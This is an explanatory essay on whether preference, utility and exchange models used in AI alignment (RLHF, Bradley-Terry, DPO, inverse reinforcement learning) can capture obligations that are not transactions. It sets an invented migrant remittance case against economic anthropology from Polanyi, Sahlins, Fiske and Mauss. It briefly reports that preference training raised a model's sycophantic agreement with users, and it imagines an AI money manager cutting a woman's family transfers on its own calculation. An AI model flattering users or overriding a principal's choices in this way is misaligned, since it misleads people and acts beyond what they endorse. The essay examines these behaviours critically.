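# Can preference and exchange models capture human values that are not transactional?

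## Preferences, exchange and obligations that are not transactions

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. In most methods, people pick one option over another, and a system learns a rule that gives the picked options higher scores. Economists have long described human behaviour in much the same way. Economic anthropology, the study of how people in different societies make a living and pass goods to one another, has documented many obligations that seem to fit this description badly. Recipients of some gifts are expected to give something back, but never to settle accounts. People hand over food because someone asks for it, send money to kin, and look after parents who can give nothing back. Social scientists have long asked whether models of preference or exchange can capture obligations like these, and alignment research has made the question a practical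 one.

In an invented case, a woman works abroad as a hospital cleaner. After rent and food she has 400 dollars a month left, and for six years she has sent 300 of it to her brother's household in the town where they grew up. She also wants a house of her own and needs 19,200 dollars to begin. Saving that will take sixteen years at her current 100 dollars a month, or four if she stops sending money and saves all 400. Her mother, who still lives in the town, is growing frail.

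An economist could see from her bank statements that she sent 300 dollars when she could have saved all 400, so she seems to rank "send 300, save 100" above "send nothing, save 400". This is a revealed preference, which an observer infers from what a person chooses and not from what she says. If *s* is the money she sends and *h* is the money she saves, the economist looks for a utility function *u*(*s*, *h*) that gives higher numbers to the options she prefers. Her choice implies that *u*(300, 100) is at least as large as *u*(0, 400). Only the order of the numbers matters, so doubling all of them would change nothing. If later statements show that she sends 250 when the transfer fee rises, or still sends 300 when her wages fall, the economist can begin to estimate how much saving she will give up for each further dollar that reaches her brother.

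An anthropologist would ask what the money is. She may be repaying her family for a field they sold to buy her ticket, or she may still count as a member of the house and be paying her share of its upkeep. The anthropologist would also ask who cooks for the mother, whether the brother has to ask for the money, and what people in the town call a daughter who stops sending it. The answers might not change this month's ranking, but they bear on what happens next. If the brother finds a well-paid job, a sister who was meeting a need can stop sending money, while one who was repaying a debt continues until she has cleared it.

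### Preference models and exchange models

A preference is a ranking of one option above another, with no reason attached. A preference model describes a person by such a ranking, which may be selfish, generous or dutiful. An exchange model is narrower and describes social life as people giving up one thing to get another that they value at least as much. A non-transactional obligation is a duty someone has because of a relationship or a need, not in return for an agreed benefit.

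Several exchange models fit the woman's behaviour. She may be paying her brother to look after their mother, keeping up her claim to a share of the family land, or making sure that someone will take her in if she loses her job. Under each model, she would stop giving money once she learned that she would get nothing in return.

Now suppose an ethnographer finds that the brother has never given her anything, never could, and that she has always known it. This would count heavily against the exchange models but not at all against the preference model, because she may simply rank her nephews' dinners above her own front door. The familiar complaint that people are not always out for something is therefore true, but it is no objection to a preference model. A critic of that model would have to show, for example, that she has no stable ranking, that she thinks it wrong even to compare the two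 options, or that the ranking leaves out something one would need to know to act well on her behalf.

A defender of the exchange model can try to stretch it by counting her clear conscience as what she gets in return. But then anything she does is an exchange, even throwing the money into the sea, if she feels better afterwards. The exchange model has then become a preference model with a misleading name. Breadth is a weakness in preference models too. If a model would have fitted anything she did, its fit with what she actually did is weak evidence that it captures anything about her.

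### Three senses of "capture"

Capturing a value can mean representing it formally, inferring it from behaviour, or using it to guide action in a way the person would endorse. People who disagree about whether preferences capture values often mean different things by "capture".

Representation is the easiest of these. If the economist's function leaves out the mother, the economist can add a term *m* for her health and let each dollar sent count for more as *m* falls. Another term can represent whether the daughter has done what a daughter should. It is hard to think of an obligation that a function could not include, although some attempts will look more natural than others.

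Inferring her motive is harder, because her bank statements would look the same whether she loved her nephews, was paying off her ticket, or feared gossip. Each motive would have led to the same choices so far, and they would lead to different choices only in situations she has not yet faced, such as when the brother gets his job. More data of the same kind would not distinguish them, so an observer needs a change in circumstances or has to ask her.

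Using such a model to guide her choices raises a further difficulty. Suppose she lets an AI system manage her money, and its utility function predicts her past choices perfectly. The system calculates that the household could get by on 200 dollars and reduces the transfer. Or it offers her brother a contract that pays 300 dollars a month for a fixed number of hours at their mother's bedside. She might be appalled by the contract even if it gets her mother better care, because it turns her brother into hired help. She might also be relieved. Some people would gladly give up their family duties, and if she is one of them, a system that held her to her town's customs would also fail her. The right choice depends on what she would endorse, and neither her past transfers nor local custom settles that.

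Each of the sections below asks all three questions, since a yes to one of them settles little about the others.

### The formalists and the substantivists

For much of the 1950s to 1970s, anthropologists argued over how widely economic choice theory applies. The dispute goes back to the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who argued that "economic" has two meanings. The formal meaning is choice under scarcity, where a person tries to get the most out of limited means. The substantive meaning is how people draw on their environment to meet their needs, whether or not they are maximising anything. According to Hann (2021), in *One Hundred Years of Substantivist Economic Anthropology*, Polanyi thought that the two meanings merged only under capitalism, when the economy became separated from its social and cultural setting. His followers, the substantivists, therefore thought that economic choice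 theory described market societies and would distort the study of any other kind. Their opponents, the formalists, held that the theory could model economic life everywhere.

The evidence did not divide the two camps cleanly. During the First World War Bronislaw Malinowski did fieldwork in the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, where gardeners grew far more yams than they could eat and gave the surplus to their chiefs and to kin on the mother's side. Malinowski used this against "economic man", who is supposed to get what he wants with the least effort. But as Hann points out, the Trobriander in Malinowski's own account schemes to get as much satisfaction as he can, and any economist would recognise him after allowing for the different institutions. The yams are good evidence against the idea that people work only for what they will consume themselves, but not against a ranking that puts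 a relative's full storehouse, or a gardener's good name, above an afternoon's rest. In hindsight, much of the quarrel seems to have had this form, with one side attacking a picture of economic man and the other defending a much more flexible theory of choice.

According to *Economic Anthropology After the Great Debate* (2012), the dispute had passed without resolution by the end of the 1960s. Hann says it lasted roughly two decades from the late 1950s, and cannot think of anyone in recent decades who would still identify as an unreconstructed member of either school. Later scholars also faulted Polanyi for overlooking how far even the most impersonal market depends on social relations and custom. The woman abroad illustrates their point. She earns a wage, pays rent and compares transfer fees, so she clearly lives in a market society, yet her brother still expects 300 dollars. If choice theory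 has a limit, it would therefore have to fall between different parts of her monthly budget rather than between market societies and other societies.

The word "value" added to the confusion. The anthropologist David Graeber separated three senses of it in *Toward an Anthropological Theory of Value* (2001). In the sociological sense, values are ideas about what is good, proper or desirable in life. In the economic sense, a thing's value is how much people want it, as measured by what they would give up to get it. In the linguistic sense, a word's value is how it differs from the other words in its system. For example, "crimson" means what it does partly because "scarlet" exists.

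All three senses of value apply to the 300 dollars. Loyalty to family is a value in the sociological sense. The economic value of sending the money is measured by what the daughter gives up for it, which is three-quarters of her savings. The transfer also marks her as a daughter who is away rather than one who has left the family, which an equal sum paid to a charity in the same town would not do. Alignment researchers mostly discuss values in the sociological sense but measure them in the economic one. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found that 82% of 94 papers used preferences as a proxy for values.

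### Kinds of reciprocity

The anthropologist is asking what kind of transfer the money is. In *Stone Age Economics* (1972), Marshall Sahlins placed transfers on a spectrum according to how strictly they require a return.

Generalized reciprocity, at one end of the range, is help that people give without fixing when, how much or in what form the receiver should give back. The receiver has some obligation, but what they give back depends on what the giver later needs and what the receiver is able to give, and they may never give anything back. In practice, the sign of generalized reciprocity is that someone keeps giving for a long time even though they have received nothing in return. For example, a grandmother might feed her grandchildren every day after school.

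In balanced reciprocity, the middle of the line, the recipient has to return something of equal worth at once or within a short, definite time. People cannot tolerate a one-way flow, and the relationship suffers if the return is late or too small. For example, if two sisters-in-law take turns minding each other's children on Saturdays and one of them does it three Saturdays in a row, she will raise it with the other.

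Negative reciprocity is the attempt to get something for nothing and get away with it. Sahlins includes haggling, gambling, trickery and theft. It also happens within families, such as when a brother tells his sister abroad that the school fees are twice what they are.

Sahlins also notes that in generalized reciprocity the relationship keeps goods moving, whereas in balanced reciprocity the movement of goods sustains the relationship. An exchange model describes the sisters-in-law well, but it is less clear whether it can describe the grandmother. A defender can say that she takes part in a kind of mutual insurance. Sahlins gives this reading some support by quoting the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard on the Nuer, cattle herders of the Upper Nile, who help those in need today because they may be in need themselves tomorrow. Yet Sahlins also remarks that some people will never be able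 to help themselves or anyone else, and goods can still flow one way to those in need for a very long time. Insurance explains this poorly, unless the giver is helping to earn a reputation among onlookers. Critics have since asked whether this kind of sharing should be called "reciprocity" at all.

Sahlins expects dealings to lean towards the generalized end among close kin and towards the negative end among strangers, and closeness depends partly on living together. Among the Mailu of New Guinea, Malinowski found that brothers who shared a house were much readier to lend and to help than equally near relatives who lived apart. Sahlins also holds that the wider the wealth gap between two people, the more the richer one has to give just to keep the relationship as friendly as it was. Moving away should therefore loosen the claims on the woman abroad, but she has also become the one with money,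 which should enlarge them, and Sahlins's scheme includes no way to work out the combined effect.

### Fiske's four relational models

The psychological anthropologist Alan Fiske draws finer distinctions, which grew out of fieldwork among the Moose of Burkina Faso. In *The Four Elementary Forms of Sociality*, Fiske (1992) argues that people everywhere organise most of their dealings with one another by combining four models. Each model determines which facts about a relationship matter.

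| Relational model | What people attend to | Household example | What the woman's 300 dollars would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | Who belongs to the group; its members count as equivalent | A couple with a joint account who do not notice who pays in or who spends | Family money, which she happens to earn |
| Authority ranking | Who stands above whom; those above get deference and give protection | A grandfather who takes the best chair and has to settle the quarrels | What a younger sister gives the head of the house, who looks after her interests at home |
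| Equality matching | How far from even they are | Parents in a baby-sitting cooperative who owe each other evenings | Her turn, after the years when he supported her |
| Market pricing | Ratios and rates, usually on one common measure | A couple who weigh a monthly car payment of 620 dollars against a summer holiday | A fair wage for the hours that someone spends nursing her mother |

Fiske adds two limiting cases. In asocial interactions one person uses another purely as a means, and in null interactions people take no account of each other.

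Market pricing need not be selfish. Favre and Sornette (2013), in *A generic model of dyadic social relationships*, count utilitarian judgments, which seek the greatest good for the greatest number, as a form of it. Market pricing is distinguished by its common measure. Fiske links each model to a type of measurement scale and argues that only market pricing lets people put a ratio on any two things that matter to them. A utility function that weighs the house against the mother therefore looks much like market pricing, even if its weights are generous.

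A single relationship can also combine several models. Favre and Sornette (2016), in *Forms of social relationships in distinct cultural settings*, quote Fiske's example of roommates who share their records freely, split the cost of petrol equally, sell each other a bicycle, and take orders from whichever of them knows the task. The woman and her brother may do the same, treating their mother's medicine as a shared expense and his motorcycle as a loan. Trouble starts when they apply different models to the same money. If he sees it as her share of a common purse and she sees it as her turn to pay, he will see no reason for the payments to stop, while she will expect her turn to end.

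An outsider who sees only the transfers may not be able to tell which model is at work. Favre and Sornette (2013) try to derive the four models from patterns of action alone, in which each of two people can do the same thing as the other, a different thing, or nothing. They identify communal sharing with the pattern in which one person acts while the other does nothing, and the two can change places. If the two can never change places, the pattern matches asocial interaction, the category that includes armed robbery. Viewed alone, the woman's support for a mother who is now too frail to do anything for her would seem to be asocial. But thirty years earlier the mother was feeding her, so over the longer period the two have changed places, which fits communal sharing.

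## How AI systems learn values from choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of the consumer based only on what people buy at given prices and incomes. It left out their satisfaction, which nobody can observe. The theory requires choices to be consistent. If a shopper buys A when she could have afforded B, she reveals a preference for A, and she should not buy B on another day when she could have afforded A.

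The woman abroad keeps to this rule if she sends 300 dollars every month, whatever her reason. She breaks it if she sends nothing the next month while her wages and the fees stay the same. But if her brother found a job in between, an economist would probably conclude that her options had changed and that she had not contradicted herself. So even a theory about behaviour alone needs someone to decide which options count as the same, and this is often the hard part with family obligations.

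### From a ranking to a number

An observer can infer a ranking from consistent choices. Economists have worked out which conditions, or axioms, a ranking must meet before they can write it as a utility function. For options without risk, three axioms are enough.

Completeness means that a person can rank any two options or rate them equally good. A woman choosing between hiring a carer for her mother and taking her mother in may prefer either option or be indifferent. The axiom rules out her being unable to compare them, though people sometimes say they can't compare such options.

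Transitivity means that if she prefers a carer over taking her mother in, and taking her mother in over a nursing home, she must also prefer a carer over a nursing home. Otherwise her ranking could go round in a circle, and numbers could not represent it, because no three numbers can each be larger than the next all the way round.

Continuity means that if a person prefers one option to another, she still prefers it after a small enough change to either.

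If her preferences are continuous, she must be willing to make trade-offs. Suppose she sends her brother 300 dollars and saves 100, and would like to save more if it cost him nothing. She then prefers sending 300 and saving 200 to what she does now. By continuity, she must still prefer saving 200 if the transfer falls by a small enough amount, perhaps a cent. She would therefore send her brother's household at least slightly less in return for another 100 dollars of savings. If an observer increases the cut until she is indifferent between the new arrangement and the old one, the size of the cut gives her rate of exchange.

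A daughter who always puts the family first and considers her savings only to break ties would refuse to give up the cent for any sum. Her ranking is complete and transitive but not continuous, and if the amounts can vary by any fraction, no utility function can represent it.

The axiom is weaker than critics sometimes suppose, though. Take the function *u* = *s* + 50*h*/(*h* + 100), where *s* is what she sends and *h* is what she saves. With 100 dollars saved, the savings term is 25, and it can never reach 50. She will give up a little of the transfer for more savings, but no amount of extra savings makes up for a 25-dollar cut in the transfer. For choices without risk, then, a continuous utility function has to allow some exchange between the two goods, but it need not let more of one make up for every loss of the other.

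The stronger claim returns when choices involve risk. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extended the approach to gambles, and their continuity condition applies to three outcomes at a time. Suppose the best outcome is a house for the daughter and good care for her mother, the middle one is good care but no house, and the worst is that her mother dies neglected. Under this condition, some gamble between the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the middle outcome. The daughter must therefore accept some chance of the worst outcome, perhaps one in ten million, to get the house. She arguably accepts such a chance already whenever she works a late shift with her phone off, though it sounds monstrous when stated as a trade.

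Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory also needs an axiom called independence. If a person prefers A to B, she must also prefer a chance of A to the same chance of B, provided the alternative outcome is the same in both cases. For example, if she prefers a flight home to a new fridge, she must prefer a half chance of the flight to a half chance of the fridge when the other half is the same in both. Fairness can conflict with this axiom. Suppose she can pay for one school place and has two nephews with equal claims. If she is indifferent between the boys, independence requires her to be indifferent between picking one and tossing a coin, yet she might well insist on the coin. A defender can reply that "got the place by a fair toss" is a different outcome from "got the place". That saves the axiom, but describing outcomes in more detail makes the theory harder to refute.

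If a person's ranking of gambles meets all these axioms, she can be described as maximising the probability-weighted average of a utility function. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities now reflect the risks she will accept. If the gap between the best and middle outcomes is a thousandth of the gap between the best and the worst, she will accept up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of the worst to try for the best instead of taking the middle outcome for certain. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how theorems of this kind lent support to the practice of inferring preferences from choices. The theorems prove that a utility function exists if a person's ranking obeys the axioms, but they don't establish whether anyone's ranking does or should obey them.

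### Noisy choices and inverse reinforcement learning

Real people waver. The woman might send 300 dollars in ten months of the year and 250 in the other two, with nothing else changed. AI researchers usually treat this as noise around a stable utility function. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the most common model of the noise is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option *c* rises exponentially with its expected utility:

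P(*c*) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of *c*)

The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and as it grows, she gets closer to always choosing the best option. If one of two options is better by one unit of utility, she picks it 73% of the time when β is 1 and more than 99% of the time when β is 5.

With β held fixed, the model treats how often people choose something as a measure of how strongly they prefer it. If someone picks tea over coffee on 99 mornings out of 100, the model infers that they care a great deal about tea, when they may have only a slight but steady preference. The model also handles bias badly, because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, people depart from the best choice in systematic ways, such as reacting to how options are framed. If the woman sends 300 because her banking app suggests it, a Boltzmann model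 will attribute the app's influence to her values.

Inverse reinforcement learning applies this kind of reasoning to behaviour over time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a numerical reward, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) by seeking a reward function that would make observed behaviour optimal. For the woman abroad, the record might list, for each month, her wage, the transfer fee, her mother's health and the amount she sent. An algorithm would look for a reward function under which those transfers were her best choices. A second system could then use that function to act for her in months the record does not cover.

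Many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, including one that gives zero to everything, since every course of action then does equally well. Even perfect information about optimal behaviour therefore does not identify the reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note. They also show how to recover more of it, under an assumption about randomness in behaviour, by observing someone with the same rewards in sufficiently different environments. An algorithm also needs an assumption about how reward and behaviour are linked before it can infer a reward. Most assume perfect optimisation, Boltzmann rationality or a related rule called causal entropy maximisation, according to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023).

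### From comparisons to a trained model

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not demonstrate. Most people could not control every joint of a simulated robot to make it do a backflip, but they can tell which of two attempts looks better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. Each answer took three to five seconds, and about an hour of such feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

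The contractors could also call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or mark them as impossible to compare. Christiano and colleagues left the incomparable pairs out of the data. This probably lost little useful information when the clips showed a robot. Applied to questions of duty, the same rule would discard the cases in which a rater thought ranking the options was a mistake.

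Developers later applied the method to language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They first train a model to imitate good answers. The model then writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a learned utility function that scores the language model's outputs during training.

To get from picks to scores they need a formula, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, then

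P(rater picks A) = exp *r*(A) / [exp *r*(A) + exp *r*(B)]

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with β absorbed into the scale of the scores. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten to both doesn't change the probabilities. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' picks as probable as possible.

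In the last step, reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards answers that score well. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the model they started with, called the reference model. The aim is then to maximise

average reward − λ × (distance from the reference model)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and the distance is a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was fitted to.

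Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The best solution to the problem above gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(*r*/λ). Turned round, this equation expresses the reward through the new and old probabilities:

*r* = λ ln(new probability / old probability) + a term shared by all answers to the prompt

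The shared term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore put the expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model directly on the choices. Their method, DPO, is simpler to run than RLHF, but it still assumes a utility function, which is now implied by the trained model's probabilities.

### What becomes of a 60–40 split

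Suppose someone asks a language model what to do about their frail mother, and the two candidate answers are "hire a carer" and "take your mother in". Suppose also that 60% of raters pick the carer. Disagreement on this scale is common. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of 37% and 23% from two earlier projects with trained raters.

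If the reward model fits this pair on its own, the Bradley-Terry formula has to return 0.6. The odds of picking the carer are 0.6 to 0.4, and the reward gap is the natural logarithm of those odds:

*r*(carer) − *r*(take her in) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

The same 0.41 can come from very different groups of raters. They may all lean slightly towards the carer but waver. They may come from two cultures, one in which paying for care is what a responsible child does and one in which it is abandonment, with nobody wavering. Or most of them may find the options impossible to compare and pick at random because they have to answer.

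*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proved that anonymous forced choices determine the average lean towards one option, but not how much of the disagreement is lasting or how many raters had no preference to report. When 60% of raters pick the carer, the paper's bounds allow the share who could not compare the options to be anything from zero to 80%. At the upper limit, 20% prefer the carer and the other 80% split evenly by chance, which adds 40% and brings the total to 60%.

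Two changes to the questionnaire would help. Developers could put the same question to the same rater again, and they could offer "can't compare" as an answer. Applying the formulas of Saravanan and colleagues to the example gives these figures:

| What the raters are like | Pick the carer when forced to choose | Switch answers when asked again | Answer "can't compare" when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
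| All lean slightly towards the carer and waver | 60% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always pick the carer, 40% never do | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% prefer the carer, 80% cannot compare | 60% | 40% | 80% |

Neither change is enough alone. Without the extra answer, for example, a group of people who waver can look the same as a group in which everyone usually finds the options incomparable. The theory assumes that a rater's second answer does not depend on the first, but someone who remembers her first answer may repeat it to be consistent. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on simulated data built to match the theory. The proof does not depend on those simulations, and collecting more answers of the old kind would not overcome the limitation it establishes.

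The raters may not favour the carer on reflection. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot separate what people value from what they pay attention to and what they pick by default. A true gap of 1 in favour of taking the mother in, combined with a default pull of 1.41 towards the more familiar answer, would produce the same 60% for the carer. A larger reward model would not help, because both explanations fit the data equally well.

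Adding a third option can even reverse the order. Suppose 60% of raters rank the carer first, then taking the mother in, then a nursing home. The other 40% rank taking her in first, then the nursing home, then the carer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley-Terry reward model combines such differing preferences by Borda count, which ranks each option by its average win rate against the others. The carer beats each rival 60% of the time. Taking her in wins 40% of the time against the carer and 100% against the nursing home, an average of 70%. If all three pairs appear equally often in the data, taking her in now gets the highest score, although 60% of raters still prefer the carer to it and nobody ranks the nursing home first.

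*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each answer a spread of possible scores instead of a single number. The spread can have two peaks when raters disagree. This format suits the problem better, but if the only evidence on a question is that 60% of anonymous raters picked the carer, the shape of the spread has to come from other questions or from the designer's assumptions.

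The model is then trained using the 0.41. Assume that the reference model recommends each option half the time. With a penalty λ of 1, the trained model recommends the carer 60% of the time, matching the raters. This rises to 69% with λ at 0.5 and 98% with λ at 0.1. With no penalty it is 100%, even if only 51% of raters picked the carer. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. They also show that the penalty carries over any bias in the reference model. If that model recommended the carer 10% of the time, training with λ at 1 would raise this to only 14%.

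Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the best solution reproduces the split in the reward model. In tests on two language models, this reduced the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model by 29% and 41%.

It is unclear whether a developer should want a model to reproduce the split. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of people believe a misconception, a language model should not repeat it in half of its answers. Some collapse is therefore welcome on factual questions. Neither policy seems right for the frail mother, because a model that always recommends the carer ignores 40% of the raters, while one that picks at random will tell some daughters to take their mothers in regardless of their circumstances. If the split comes from two cultures, the model should find out which kind of family is asking. If most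 raters could not compare the options, it should perhaps lay out the choice without ranking it. A developer who has only forced choices cannot tell which of these responses is needed.

### Preference data in 2026

The papers that introduced these methods date from 2000 to 2023. Developers have since changed how they train models, but they still use comparisons. *WildTrace* (2026) lists imitation of good answers, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three main parts of current training after the initial stage on raw text. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that pairwise comparisons are still common and that Bradley-Terry is the most common basis for reward models. It also warns that comparisons are judgements made under instructions, time pressure and cultural context, so they are not ground truth in the way that answers to mathematics problems are.

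Reinforcement learning relies less on human comparisons than it did. One widely used version replaces the learned reward model with a program that checks answers against fixed rules, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains. The training data there are mathematics problems and instructions that a program can verify, such as a limit on length. A program like this cannot check whether a daughter should take her mother in. For questions like that, the training signal still has to come from human comparisons, another model's judgement or written principles.

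The comparisons often no longer come from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the data behind OLMo 3, a family of open models. For 125,000 of its preference pairs, developers took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model, assuming the large model's answer would be better. For other pairs, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected answers from the outputs of 23 open models. DPO, the formula Rafailov and colleagues wrote for human preferences, was applied to this data even though "preferred" in the 125,000 pairs means only "written by the larger model". In the 7-billion-parameter version, the DPO stage more than doubled the rate at which the model agreed with users sycophantically.

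The leading commercial developers describe their training in broader terms. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 lists users, human trainers and researchers among its sources of training material, and also describes reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. For the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes better alignment to changes ranging from the initial training data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. That grading could use human comparisons, a rule-based checker or another AI system. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes both human and model-generated preferences as training signals. On this evidence, preference data remain a standard part of training in 2026, but developers also use other signals, and the share of preference data that records a person's choice may be falling.

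### Preferentism and the audit of 94 papers

Using preference data does not commit a developer to a theory of value, since someone might use RLHF simply because it works. The theory is preferentism, the view that preferences are an adequate account of values and the right alignment target, meaning the thing an AI system should be aligned with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticise the view, divide it into four theses:

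- People act, at least approximately, to satisfy their preferences as fully as possible, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
- To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- An AI system is aligned with one person if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
- An AI system is aligned with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

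Zhi-Xuan and colleagues group these theses together and think that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. One can accept some and reject others. For example, the system that predicted the woman's transfers perfectly and then cut them fits the first thesis but is a problem for the third.

The best evidence on how common these assumptions are comes from Smart and colleagues' audit of 94 papers. They found that 82% of the papers used preferences as a proxy for values, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 87% used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly. Only 9% based values on principles.

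The 82% may overstate the figure for the whole field because of how Smart and colleagues chose their sample. They started from four influential papers, collected 576 that cited them between 2016 and 2024, and kept 94 that dealt substantially with value alignment. One of the four was the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, and two others were about training language models with human feedback. Papers that cite those three are more likely than most to use preferences. Smart and colleagues find the 87% unsurprising, because utility maximisation is built into RLHF. The sample also ends in 2024, so the audit doesn't cover the newer training methods.

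The readers who scored the papers also disagreed on several questions. They agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or principles, and 84.2% on utility maximisation. They agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a paper defined values, and only 51% on whether it treated values as fixed or changing. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen questions in their table average about 70%. The findings on preferences and utility are therefore more reliable than the 79% figure, and the finer classifications deserve little weight.

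### The case for learning from choices

The practical case for preferences is strong. Choices are observable and plentiful. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people can compare two clips more easily than they can give an absolute score, and that non-experts can make these comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues add that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Preferences also let developers train a model without first finding the correct theory of a value such as filial duty.

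There is also a moral case for an AI system to follow the woman's choices, which is that nobody else then has to decide what a good daughter does. A system that set her preferences aside would need some other authority, such as her brother, her town, a company or a philosopher, and she has good reason to distrust each of them. Economists who measure welfare by whether people's preferences are satisfied can argue similarly that people are usually the best judges of their own lives.

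Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, sees several advantages in aligning AI with revealed preferences. The data are accessible, economists have studied the approach closely, and a system that tracks preferences can respond in real time and avoid doing things that nobody wants. Gabriel nonetheless concludes that revealed preferences are not a sufficient guide, partly for practical reasons. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and behaviour shows people's preferences only in situations they have met. The woman's monthly transfers, for example, are poor evidence of what she would want done if her mother had a stroke.

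Gabriel's other objections concern why a system should act on a preference even when it has identified that preference correctly. People choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or too little concern for the future. They also adapt their preferences to deprivation. A daughter who learned early that a house of her own was not for girls like her may never save for one, and a system that followed her choices would help keep her from having one. A defender of preference models can answer both points by appealing to the preferences people would have if they were informed and thinking clearly. But nobody can observe those preferences, so this answer loses much of the practical advantage of learning from choices.

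Gabriel also objects that automatically counting people's preferences about how others behave could restrict those others' freedom. The brother's wish that his sister keep sending money is such a preference, and so is the town's low opinion of daughters who stop. A system that gave these preferences full weight could trap her, but ignoring them would leave out much of what the obligation consists of. Deciding which expectations have a proper claim on her requires a standard beyond the preferences themselves.

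The appeal to people's own judgement is also weaker for RLHF than for Samuelson's shoppers. A shopper pays for what she picks and takes it home. A rater who prefers "hire a carer" is judging an answer meant for someone else, gives up nothing by picking it, and is not affected by what happens to the mother. If the woman abroad consults a model trained on that choice, the advice she gets is based on the rater's idea of a good answer and does not yet reflect her own judgement.

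## Gifts that must be returned

A migrant paying off her ticket can stop once she has paid. Some gifts create a different kind of debt, in which the receiver has to give something back but would cause offence by trying to end all obligation to the giver. The French sociologist Marcel Mauss wrote the classic study of such gifts, *The Gift*, in 1925. According to Yan's *Gifts* (2020), Mauss found three obligations behind gift exchange all over the world: to give, to accept what others give, and to give something in return.

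Suppose a neighbour brings the woman's brother a dozen eggs as a gift in Mauss's sense. The brother owes something in return, but the neighbour has named neither the thing nor the date, so the brother has to work out for himself what would be decent. A free gift would leave him owing nothing. In barter, the two would have settled what the eggs were worth before he took them, and with a loan they would have agreed what he was to pay back and when.

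People from different societies can mistake one of these for another. Early European settlers in North America often assumed that presents from Native Americans were free and resented it when their hosts expected something back, which is how the expression "Indian giver" arose. The hosts saw a present as the start of a series of exchanges and found guests who gave nothing in return unfriendly and untrustworthy.

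### Shells, yams and banana leaves

Some of Mauss's best evidence came from the Trobriand Islands, where Malinowski had described a system of exchange called the Kula. Men on the Trobriands and the surrounding islands pass two kinds of shell ornament from partner to partner. Red necklaces go clockwise round the ring of islands and white armshells go the other way, so a man who gives armshells can only get a necklace in return. Partnerships last for life, and in Malinowski's day a commoner had a few partners while a chief could have hundreds. A man who kept an ornament for more than a year or two got a reputation for stinginess.

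Say a man gives a visiting partner a fine pair of armshells. The partner now owes him an equally fine necklace. A year later the man sails to the partner's island, but the partner has nothing good enough and gives him a small necklace to show good faith. The man must repay that with a small pair of armshells, and the partner still owes him for the fine pair. When the partner gets a better necklace, he decides whether it is a fair return. The man can sulk or boast that he is more generous, but he may not bargain. Trobrianders do bargain over combs and wooden dishes. They call that *gimwali*, and they use the word to sneer at anyone who conducts the Kula too hastily.

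*Gifts and Commodities* (Gregory, 2020) reports that the shells also have ranks, ten of them in the district of Kiriwina. Only a top-ranking necklace can repay a top-ranking armshell, and no number of lesser necklaces will do. This rule need not reflect people's tastes. A man might prefer twenty small necklaces to one famous one, but the twenty would still not repay the debt.

The islanders' yam gifts follow kinship. Trobrianders trace descent through women, but a wife moves to her husband's village. Her children belong to the line she shares with her brother, who acts as their guardian from a distance.

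| Who gives | What they give | Who gets it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man | The best of his yam harvest | His married sister's household | He has to provide for her, and her children are his heirs |
| The sister's husband | Shell valuables or a pig, from time to time | His wife's brother | He owes a return for the yams |
| The sister's sons, once grown | Work, and a share of any payments he has to make | Their mother's brother | He has been their guardian |
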